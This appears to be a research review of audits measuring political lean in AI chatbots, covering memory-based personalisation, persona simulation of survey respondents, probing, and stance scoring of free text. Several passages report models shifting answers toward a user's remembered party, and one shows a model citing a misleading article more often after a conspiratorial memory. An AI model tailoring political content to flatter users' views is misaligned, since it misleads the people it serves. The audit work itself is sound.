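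After the discussion of abortion, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, which had not come up before. When asked, every system could place the user correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal, but only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion. The other systems had enough information to guess what the user wanted to hear, but apparently didn't use it. This is a reason for caution about the inferred-asker theory, which requires models to act on a much weaker clue, the format of a question.

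### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

Commercial chatbots can also learn about a user from earlier conversations. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory to keep details that are useful across conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks. When an auditor sends questions through an API, the model normally has no such history.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that used real accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers did not pass this information on to ChatGPT.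 Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts.

The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. One was about how tariffs had affected the country. Each participant's account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told which answers had used memory.

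ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so some of the difference between any two answers is due to chance. The researchers measured this by repeating the questions. Two answers differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more when ChatGPT used memory for one of them than when it used memory for neither, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

The researchers summarise this as personalised answers containing more partisan slant, which goes slightly beyond what the comparison shows. A larger difference shows that memory changed the slant, but the change could also be from a slanted answer to a neutral one. The second result shows that, with memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

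Both effects are small. If Democrats and Republicans were affected equally, memory would separate their answers to the same question by about 0.2 standard deviations. The judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for recommended a particular candidate. The researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised, because they found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

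The figures are preliminary, and their description has already changed. Tameez (2026), in an item also titled *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quoted a version from nine days earlier. In that version, answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The design may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. With memory off, a chatbot can often still access a person's name, approximate location and usage data. Any adjustment to those details would affect both sets of answers and cancel out in the comparison. The results also come from one product over four days, and from people willing to let researchers send questions through their accounts. The judges rated how favourable answers were to a party, not how well they matched a population's opinions, so the results can't be converted into alignment scores.

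The political scientist Adam Berinsky and two colleagues are also studying chatbots' answers to real voters. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they considered it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

### What a single remembered fact changes

A field audit shows what happens in real accounts, but not which remembered details matter. To control what the models remembered, Hagar (2026) wrote the memory himself in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. In October 2026, he had three GPT-6-series models and three Claude models answer five questions about the midterms, with one sentence of memory or none. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers plus one article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. He scored the political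 balance of the first three sources cited in each answer from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right).

A memory that the user identified as a Republican moved the balance to the right by 0.125, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of the answers. A memory that the user identified as a Democrat moved it to the left by 0.035, which was not clearly different from zero.

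Hagar suggests that the sources already leaned left, leaving less room to shift further. But without any memory, the models' averages were between −0.10 and −0.36, well short of the limit of −1. Limited room is therefore a weaker explanation here than in the questionnaire study, and some of the asymmetry may be real. However, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shifted significantly for Republicans when the models were tested individually.

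Hagar tested indirect clues with memories that the user was a college professor, one of the most Democratic occupations in the country, or a real estate broker, one of the most Republican. Neither changed the balance significantly, and the broker's sources moved very slightly to the left. A memory about both distrust of the mainstream media and a theory about the integrity of the election had a larger effect, moving the balance to the right by 0.123 and raising the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the misleading article from 24 to 54 percent. The three OpenAI models never cited it.

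The occupation results may help explain why the Princeton effects were so small. A real account's memory may contain a person's job, hobbies and unfinished projects but not their party. If models respond mainly to explicit statements, most users would get answers close to the default, while those who had told the chatbot their politics would get different ones. Averaging over all 160 participants would hide that difference.

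## Asking the model to answer as a member of a group

A model that leans towards liberals by default might still answer like a conservative when told to. If this worked well, the default lean would matter less, because users and researchers could ask for whichever viewpoint they needed. Steering prompts tell the model whose views to express, whereas the identity cues in the previous section described the person asking.

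Steering is also used for "silicon sampling", in which a language model answers a questionnaire in place of human respondents, usually once for each of many personas (descriptions of real or invented people). Market-research firms already sell panels of these simulated people, so an audit of steering also tests whether the panels can replace a poll.

### How OpinionQA measures steering

Santurkar and colleagues prompted their nine models to answer 500 divisive questions as members of 22 groups, including Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish people. They wrote three prompts for each group. The QA prompt began with an earlier survey question, such as one about party affiliation, and the group's answer to it. The BIO prompt gave the same information as a free-text reply to a question about the respondent's background. The PORTRAY prompt told the model to pretend to be a member of the group.

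The steering score uses whichever prompt came closest to the group on each question:

$$S_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\ \max_{c \,\in\, \{\text{QA, BIO, PORTRAY}\}} A\big(D_m(q;c),\, D_G(q)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the Wasserstein alignment score for a single question, $D_m(q;c)$ is the model's answer distribution after prompt $c$, and $D_G(q)$ is the group's own distribution.

All the models except ada matched the groups somewhat better with steering. In most cases the match improved by a similar amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gap between groups.

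The formula also makes steering look more effective than it is, because it uses the best prompt for each question. Choosing that prompt requires the group's real answers, which someone trying to predict them doesn't have. If describing the group changed the score only at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each prompt, the best of the three would still beat the default by about 0.04 on average. Part of the modest improvement may therefore come from taking the best of three attempts.

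Later models gained even less from a single prompt. *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*) compared plain questions with questions that began "Imagine you are" and named a group. The 92 questions came from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey about science and health. The table averages the alignment scores of five models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B.

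| How the model answered | No group named | Group named |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time, same prompt five times | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| One answer at a time, five rewordings | 0.641 | 0.664 |
| Written percentages | 0.801 | 0.811 |

Naming the group changed the average score by at most 0.023, and for some models and surveys it lowered the score. Asking for percentages instead of single answers raised the score by about 0.15, partly because five single answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution.

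### Averages, spread and individual answers

Researchers may want a simulation to reproduce a group's average opinion, the spread of opinions within the group, or the answers of its individual members. A simulation can get one of these right and another wrong. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and two models predict each person's rating.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | David | Average |
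|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both models get the average right. Model A makes a divided group look unanimous and gets nobody's answer right. Model B reproduces the spread of answers exactly, so its alignment score is 1, but it predicts the wrong side for every person. Model B would work for estimating how many people support the proposal, but not for identifying them.

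Comparing groups requires more accurate averages than describing one group. If two groups' true averages are 3.0 and 3.3, a model that misses each by 0.2 can reverse their order. A model might also be right about women as a whole but wrong about older and younger women separately. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found this kind of inconsistency in GPT-4's and Llama 3.1's answers on abortion and unauthorised immigration. The models also under-represented minority opinions.

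A change to the prompt can improve individual predictions while making the overall distribution less accurate. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, using six facts about each person, such as age, education and party. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, writing the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals, by a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. But it also moved the overall distribution of the model's answers further from the real one.

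On the other question, whether vaccines are safe, the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini gave agreeing answers for all 340 people, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave disagreeing answers for 34 percent, although only 4 percent actually disagreed. About a quarter of the real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, but the models gave that answer for at most 5 percent. Claude's average error on the five-point scale was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. This would fit a stereotype of Republicans as vaccine opponents, which is much more extreme than the views these Republicans expressed.

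### Personas that agree too much

In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3, answered 20 questions as each of 978 respondents to a national survey. The models were given each respondent's demographic details and political ideology, but none of their views on the environment. The models' answers had 27.9 percent less variance than the respondents' own. The models generally overstated the concern of less concerned groups and understated that of more concerned groups.

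The compression was uneven, and the models exaggerated the real difference in climate concern between very conservative people and moderates. Compared with their errors for moderates, they underestimated very conservative people's concern by a further 0.077 on the study's scaled score.

The models' errors also depended on combinations of traits. Among White and Hispanic Americans, women were more concerned about the climate than men. Among Black Americans, women were slightly less concerned than men, but the models predicted that they would be more concerned, as in the other groups. An audit by gender alone would have shown only that the models slightly underestimated women's concern. The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak, because only about a tenth of the data, from roughly 100 people, came from Black respondents, and the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Results for smaller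 groups, such as very conservative Black men, are even less reliable.

The problem persisted with newer models in a South Korean study. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1, answer as 640 Korean personas. Each persona made eight choices between two policies. The answers differed from national survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

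The researchers tested how much GPT-6 Sol benefited from each addition to the persona.

| What the prompt stated | Average gap from the survey, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the respondent | 41 |
| The respondent is a Korean citizen | 39 |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 |
| The same, with a written life story | 31 |

The four demographic facts helped, but the life story added nothing. On housing policy, 98 percent of the full personas chose loosening income limits for home loans over reserving more housing for young families, while the population split 53 to 47. The researchers also used the surveys' original format, which had more options and asked for a first and second choice. In that format, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical pairs of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people with the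 same traits.

GPT-6 Sol's personas were also no better than chance at showing which groups favoured a policy more. They matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Only 39 of the real differences exceeded 5 points, and sampling error alone can produce a difference of nearly 6 points between two groups of 600 people, so some of the directions the personas were tested against may be due to chance. But the personas did no better on the 39 larger differences, matching 14 and reversing 19.

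The models did better on a more partisan issue. Jang and colleagues also built personas from the records of 498 South Koreans surveyed in 2017 about whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and this time the profiles included party affiliation. Where real groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified the more supportive one. They still got overall support badly wrong. Depending on the model, between 29 and 89 percent of the personas who took a side wanted to resume construction, compared with 57 percent of the real panel. Yet when the researchers asked without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had later recommended finishing the reactors.

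### Answering for a label instead of a person

Pew Research Center gave a language model the demographic profile and earlier survey answers of each member of its panel, then had the model complete new questionnaires as that person. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that these "digital twins" estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith also reports in a companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

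The same model can show both exaggerated differences and the compression found in the climate study, depending on how an auditor records its answers. Suppose a model gives every Democratic persona a 55 percent chance of agreeing with a statement and every Republican persona a 45 percent chance, while the real parties are 40 points apart. An auditor who averages the probabilities finds a gap of 10 points and concludes that the model flattens the difference. An auditor who records only each persona's most likely answer finds that every Democrat agrees and every Republican disagrees, a gap of 100 points.

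Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, averaged the probabilities. They tested eleven open-weight models on 1,000 Pew respondents and 1,513 Americans from another survey. Each model received eight of a person's answers to other questions, with or without a 15-fact demographic profile of that person. They then looked at between-group differences that were at least 5 points and too large to be sampling error.

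On the Pew questions, a typical model reproduced 22.6 percent of these differences without the profile and 41.8 percent with it. Most of the differences it didn't reproduce were too small or missing in its answers. In both surveys, the typical simulated difference was about a fifth the size of the real one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to the person or to the demographic label by swapping the profiles at random, so that each person's eight answers came with a stranger's demographics. One question asked about owning stocks or funds outside a retirement account. People with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own them than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the gap in the simulated answers was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income shown in the prompt, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their real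 income, which shows that the models were responding largely to the label.

Researchers often check simulated respondents by testing whether they reproduce known differences between groups. This check is weak because a model can pass it by attaching typical answers to group labels, even if it learns little from the individuals.

Given a group label, a typical model reproduced 76 percent of the differences between groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of the differences in attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. Models reversed some of the differences in attitudes. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that providing an adequate retirement income is not the federal government's responsibility, but in seven of the eleven models atheists were more likely to say so. These personas may reflect what people write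 about a group more than what its members think, like the simulated Russians who disapproved of premarital sex far more often than real Russians did.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a conventional statistical model to the same information. It reproduced 82 percent of the Pew differences, compared with about 60 percent for the best language models, including three commercial ones. The statistical model had an advantage because it had learned from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. Its performance shows that the information in the prompts was useful, but it could not replace a language model on a question that no pollster has asked.

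### Predicting one person's answers

Predictions for individuals can be close to worthless when a model is given only demographic details. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Each model answered 42 questions for 685 people per country, using a description of each person based on up to 20 facts.

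When the description of a person contained only gender and age, Qwen's averages for the 30 countries had almost no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03 across questions). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, while the full description gave 0.44. A much simpler method, averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries, ranked countries about as well and came far closer to their actual averages.

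Within a country, the correlation between the simulated and real answers of individuals was never above 0.028 for a typical question, whichever of the two models and prompt styles Wang used. Rerunning the same prompts would have changed nearly all the variation among Qwen's simulated Swedes, for instance. A conventional regression on five demographic facts, fitted to the real answers, reached 0.210, so the models' low correlations were not due only to a lack of information. Even the regression explains less than 5 percent of the differences between people, so demographics alone can't be expected to predict individuals well.

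The prompts account for part of the failure. For 39 of the questions, the prompt gave a range of numbers without explaining which end meant what. The model ranked the countries almost exactly backwards on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where a low number meant agreement. Labelling the ends of the scale fixed most such reversals and, on the 22 questions where Wang tried it, raised the individual correlation from 0.010 to 0.079. "Near zero" therefore describes these two small models with this prompt, but it isn't a limit on what language models can do.

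More information about each person can help considerably. Kinzinger (2026) built digital twins from participants' earlier answers in a long-running German survey, and the best version predicted 78.8 percent of held-out answers correctly, with a correlation of 0.590. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that used interviews with over 1,000 Americans and reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent, which is accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people gave the same answer 80 percent of the time, a twin with that relative accuracy would be right 68 percent of the time. But extra information does not always help. According to Wang, Shan and Ku, a later version of the *Funhouse Mirrors* study found that twins with hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins that had only demographics.

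### Estimating percentages instead of playing a part

Frontier models do much better at a different task, estimating a group's answers from the national result. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked them to estimate the percentages for a group within that country, such as an age band. In 382 cases, the group differed from its country by more than sampling error. The models got the direction of these differences right about 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting a repeat of the national figure as half right. When they predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87 to 88 percent of the time.

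Imam sells a competing model, so he had no obvious reason to make Claude look good. But a simple statistical baseline that used only how each group had usually differed from the national figure on earlier questions scored 76.8 percent. Many groups differ from their country in much the same way across questions, so a model can score well with little information about the particular question.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Korean ones, because the researchers set very different tasks. Claude started from the correct national figure and only had to adjust it. On one set of more recent surveys, the Claude models had an average error of between 3.7 and 3.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for repeating the national figure. The Korean personas had to produce both the national level and the group differences without any real figures. Imam also excluded differences that could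 be sampling error, while Jang and colleagues counted every difference, however small.

The questions probably matter too. Imam used large European surveys, many of which repeat the same questions for years, so Claude may have seen earlier results in its training data. By contrast, little has probably been written about whether older or younger Koreans prefer flexible working hours to higher parental-leave payments.

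Model quality explains only part of the difference in results. Larger models reproduced more of the Pew differences than smaller ones from the same families, by 6 to 18 percentage points. But when GPT-6 Sol, a recent commercial model, answered as a set of Korean personas, its answers were about as far from the population's as those of the other models. The comparison by Kambhatla and colleagues is more informative because it held the models and questions fixed. Asking for percentages instead of single answers still made a large difference.

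The American and European results on direction are also more similar than they appear. In the study by Wang and colleagues, when a model's answers showed a clear difference between groups, the direction was right about eight times in nine, almost the same rate as Claude's. The smaller models mainly failed to show differences at all. A model can therefore help guess which of two groups is more supportive of something, even though its simulated members poorly reflect how many people in either group support it.

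### Opinions in the model's internal states

The reactor example suggests that models can contain information about a population that their personas do not reflect. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for such information inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. Researchers can "probe" these numbers, usually by training a simple predictor to infer some fact from them.

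The researchers recovered opinions for 22 demographic groups from inside the models, and these matched the real answer distributions 52 to 66 percent better than the models' outputs did. The information appeared quickly in the middle layers. The researchers traced its loss to the final step, the unembedding, which turns the internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. If the information disappears there, a model can produce a poor answer distribution over the letters A to D despite having a good internal estimate of the group's opinion. This fits the evidence that models' letter probabilities are often poor even when their written percentages are good.

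A well-known weakness of probing is that a predictor trained on human answers may learn some of the pattern itself instead of finding it in the model. Jahanparast and colleagues reduced this worry with a second experiment. They identified internal features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers closer to those groups or further from them. The model must therefore use at least some of this information when it answers. The experiment does not show that the information reflects what members of a group actually think, since a stereotype could also have a distinct internal feature.

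### Correcting the answers with human data

A small amount of human data can correct a model's answers if its errors are consistent. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that takes the share a model gives to an answer option and returns a corrected share. If a model tends to give an option 90 percent when 65 percent of people choose it, the regression lowers such figures. The correction raised alignment scores in 94.8 percent of the combinations of model, survey and method, by an average of 16.3 percent, and as few as five human examples could be enough. But the match with some groups got worse.

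Part of the improvement may come from simply flattening the models' answers. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for prompts that named no group were exactly 0.803, although they came from four different models. The regression had probably given every option the same share regardless of the models' answers, which would make the "aligned" models identical to a uniform guesser and give them all the same score. The corrected scores were higher, between 0.817 and 0.898, when the models had written percentages for a named group, so the models did contribute something there.

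Fine-tuning the model takes more computation. Jahanparast and colleagues report that reading opinions from a model's internal states works about as well as fine-tuning, with nearly 300 times less computation. Imam fine-tuned an open model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. On new questions from familiar surveys, its error was 12 percent lower than that of a statistical model based on groups' past answers. On a separate set of new questions, the Claude models were more accurate, although they had not been trained this way. Imam has not released the model or named the surveys, so nobody else can repeat the test.

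Training that brings a model's answer shares closer to people's on each question may still not reproduce how opinions on different questions are related. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making Microsoft's small Phi-3 model answer for ten groups, such as Germans, liberals and women. They used a persona prompt and OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts from each group. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, OpinionGPT came closer to the groups' answer shares. The researchers then checked whether answers to different questions were correlated across groups in the same way as in the human data, for example whether groups that rated religion as more important also scored higher on the same other questions. The persona prompt did slightly better on this test, but neither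 method came close to the human pattern. That pattern is itself a rough estimate, because it is based on only ten groups, many of which overlap.

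## Free text, writing tasks and voting advice

Most of the audits so far recorded a letter, a number or a percentage, but people usually ask chatbots for explanations, essays or advice. A lean in survey answers affects them only if it also appears in those responses.

### When the letter and the written answer differ

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 OpinionQA questions on public issues to six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and read each reply in two ways. They recorded which option letter was most likely to come first, which is the information letter-based audits use, and which option the model chose in its full reply.

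The answer with the highest letter probability often differed from the model's written answer. The mismatch rate was 66.2 percent for the smallest Llama model and 13.3 percent for the largest. When a chat model begins with "Sure" or declines to answer, the letter probabilities describe a reply it was unlikely to give. The smallest Llama model refused about half of the questions, and refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable number had other causes.

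The letters were also easier to sway. When one prompt illustrated the format with a made-up question and the line "Answer: C", the largest Llama model favoured C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers varied more.

In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the options came in a different order. Some of that stability may come from refusals, because a model that declines in every order is consistent. The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in one model whose option letters and written answers usually agreed anyway.

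These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the larger Llama models had fewer mismatches, so the problem is probably smaller in current chatbots. It also matters less for the models trained on human feedback in the first US audit, because they put much of their probability on the answer letters. But if a model rarely answers with a letter, its letter probabilities are poor evidence about the text its users read.

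### Survey questions without the options

Researchers can also let the model answer in its own words instead of choosing from options. In earlier work with the Political Compass Test, this changed two models' answers on about a third of the statements. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used statements from that test and from the much better documented World Values Survey. They gave 11 models 30 versions of each of 89 statements and collected three answers from each model to every version, or 88,110 answers in all.

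The versions included a political opposite of each statement. One survey statement praises a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections, and its opposite praises a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. The researchers measured lean as

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{(A_R - D_R) - (A_L - D_L)}{2}$$

where $A_R$ and $D_R$ are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and $A_L$ and $D_L$ are the same shares for left-wing statements. The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so a general tendency to agree can't create a lean.

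No model was clearly on the right. In all three open model families, the instruction-tuned versions were further left than the base versions. The base versions scored around zero, but their answers were poorer and the estimates of their positions were less certain. GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, while GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 and some other models, but the lean did not depend on it.

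As with the political quizzes, zero on this scale is not the centre of public opinion. If 60 percent of a population took the left-wing side of every statement, the population would score −0.2.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models' free-text answers with Americans' answers. They asked three small models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender in three formats: multiple choice, ratings of agreement and open answers. The table shows the average of the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances from Americans' answers, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

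| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement ratings | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.317 | 0.171 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.409 |

Mistral was the closest of the three models in multiple choice and the furthest in agreement ratings, while the reverse was true of Gemma. An auditor who used only one format could have picked either model as the most representative, depending on the format.

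The good results for ratings are partly due to how the scores were calculated. The researchers turned each answer option into a statement, asked the model how much it agreed, and rescaled the average ratings to add up to one. If a model rates four options at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, rescaling gives shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. These shares look like the answers of a divided population, even though the same model might choose the first option every time in multiple choice.

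In all three models, open answers were further from Americans' answers than those in the other two formats. The study's text places open answers between the other two formats, but its table of results does not. Free text is closer to ordinary use, but it did not make these models more representative. The comparison is uneven because the Americans had chosen from listed options rather than answering in their own words.

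On a separate test of gender stereotypes, the format changed whether the models answered at all. Some questions ask, for example, whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths when the passage gives no way to tell. On a scale where 100 means always choosing the stereotype, Mistral scored 16.4 in multiple choice and 1.4 in free text, where it nearly always replied that it could not tell. It went from the most biased of the three models to the least. A forced choice can bring out a preference that a model rarely expresses in free text.

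### Turning text into a score

To count free-text answers, researchers have to give each one a label, such as "agree", "neutral" or "refused". Some use a stance classifier, a model trained on labelled examples for this task. Others instruct a general-purpose language model, called a model judge, to label the answers, or ask people to rate them.

Classifiers can be very accurate when the task is narrow and the training examples resemble the text they classify. Wang and colleagues first matched replies to survey options by searching for the options' wording, which gave the right label 55 percent of the time. A Mistral model given no examples was right 35 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96 percent after training on 80 labelled replies and to 99 percent with about 1,000.

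Open political statements are harder to classify. An off-the-shelf classifier performed so badly for Faulborn and colleagues that they retrained it on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled. They then kept only the labels in which the classifier was at least 90 percent confident. This filter gave good accuracy but discarded about a third of the data, probably not at random. A reply that weighs both sides is harder to label than one that begins "I agree", so the filter may have made the models look more opinionated than they were.

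Model judges need less preparation, but researchers still have to check them against people. For *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled 500 texts on political issues as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal. They disagreed on 14 texts. The researchers tried 13 models as judges, and the best, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The score rose to 0.88 when they merged "only" and "mostly". The model often got the strength of a stance wrong but almost never mistook support for opposition.

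Two judge models can also apply different standards of fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. The gap between the two judges was largest for Meta's Llama 4.

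A judge's overall accuracy matters less than whether it errs equally on both sides. Suppose a model writes 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing texts, and the judge labels 48 of the left-wing texts and 40 of the right-wing texts correctly and calls the rest neutral. The judge is right 88 percent of the time, but the audit would show a left lean of 8 points even though the model is balanced.

### Everyday writing requests

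*IssueBench* attempted to audit models using the kinds of requests people really make. Röttger and colleagues drew 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening messages in real conversations with chatbots. They combined every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every issue ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), which gave about 2.49 million prompts.

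The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 on 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses to each prompt. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue when at least half of its texts on the neutrally worded issue fell into the same category. Every model had a default stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. Its stance was neutral on 69 of these and for or against on the other 111.

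Some of those 111 are not a problem, since few people would want a balanced essay about domestic violence or white supremacy. But GPT-4o mini was also consistently positive about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided, while it was usually neutral on "the ethics of abortion". The wording may explain some of this contrast, because a phrase like "the ethics of" prompts discussion, whereas "helping the homeless" already sounds like a good thing.

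To look for a party lean, the researchers matched 20 issues with polls on iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. For both the voters and the models' texts, they subtracted the share against from the share in favour, giving each a score from −1 to 1. The models' scores were closer to those of Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On average, they differed from Democrats' scores by about 0.3 and from Republicans' by about 0.8.

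This is good evidence that the lean found with questionnaires also appears in ordinary writing, at least in 2024 models. The size of the lean is less certain, because twenty issues may not represent American politics and the website's volunteers are not a probability sample. The models also didn't reproduce Democratic opinion. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models' texts opposed it (about −0.5). On half of the issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters.

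Users who asked for one side of an issue usually got it. GPT-4o mini wrote mainly positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when told to be positive, and mainly negative texts on 197 when told to be negative. It often added points from the other side. The more positive its default texts on an issue were, the harder it was to get a purely negative one.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

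In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method for Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting guides, added 10 of their own, and paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks in Swedish, such as policy briefs, speeches and social media posts. Each pairing had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 24,717 prompts. In July and August, they gave these prompts to six models and collected about 148,000 texts.

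Each text received a score from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it). When asked to write about a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 produced 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. The average, which excludes three refusals, is −0.46. The voting guides had placed the eight parliamentary parties on the same scale, but without a zero, so the researchers could average the distance between a model and each party over the 97 proposals.

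For each model, the table gives the number of issues on which at least half of its texts were neutral or wholly supportive, and its average distance from four of the parties, listed from left to right. The Moderates led the government at the time.

| Model | Neutral issues | Supportive issues | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
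| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as showing that most models end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

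That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a model that wrote only neutral texts would look closest to whichever party took the mildest positions. It would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from each party would be the average strength of that party's positions, which is between 1 and 2. Every distance in the table is in that range. A place in the middle may therefore reflect few opinions rather than moderate ones, as with the models that chose the midpoint in the European audit.

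The models also tended to support whatever they were asked to write about. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when given neutral prompts. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a proposal from the other side of the same debate. The prompts may be partly responsible, since one that the researchers present as neutral asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is practically a request for support.

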